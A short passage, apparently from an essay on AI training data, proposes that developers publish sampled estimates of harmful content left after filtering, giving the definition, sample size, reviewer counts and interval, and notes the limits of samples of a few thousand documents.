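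A developer could report an estimate in little space by stating its definition of harmful content, the number of kept documents it sampled at random, the number reviewers judged harmful, and the resulting interval. Reflection already scores random samples of several thousand documents when it designs its quality filters. A sample of that size is too small for rare hazards, but the result would still be more than most developers have published.
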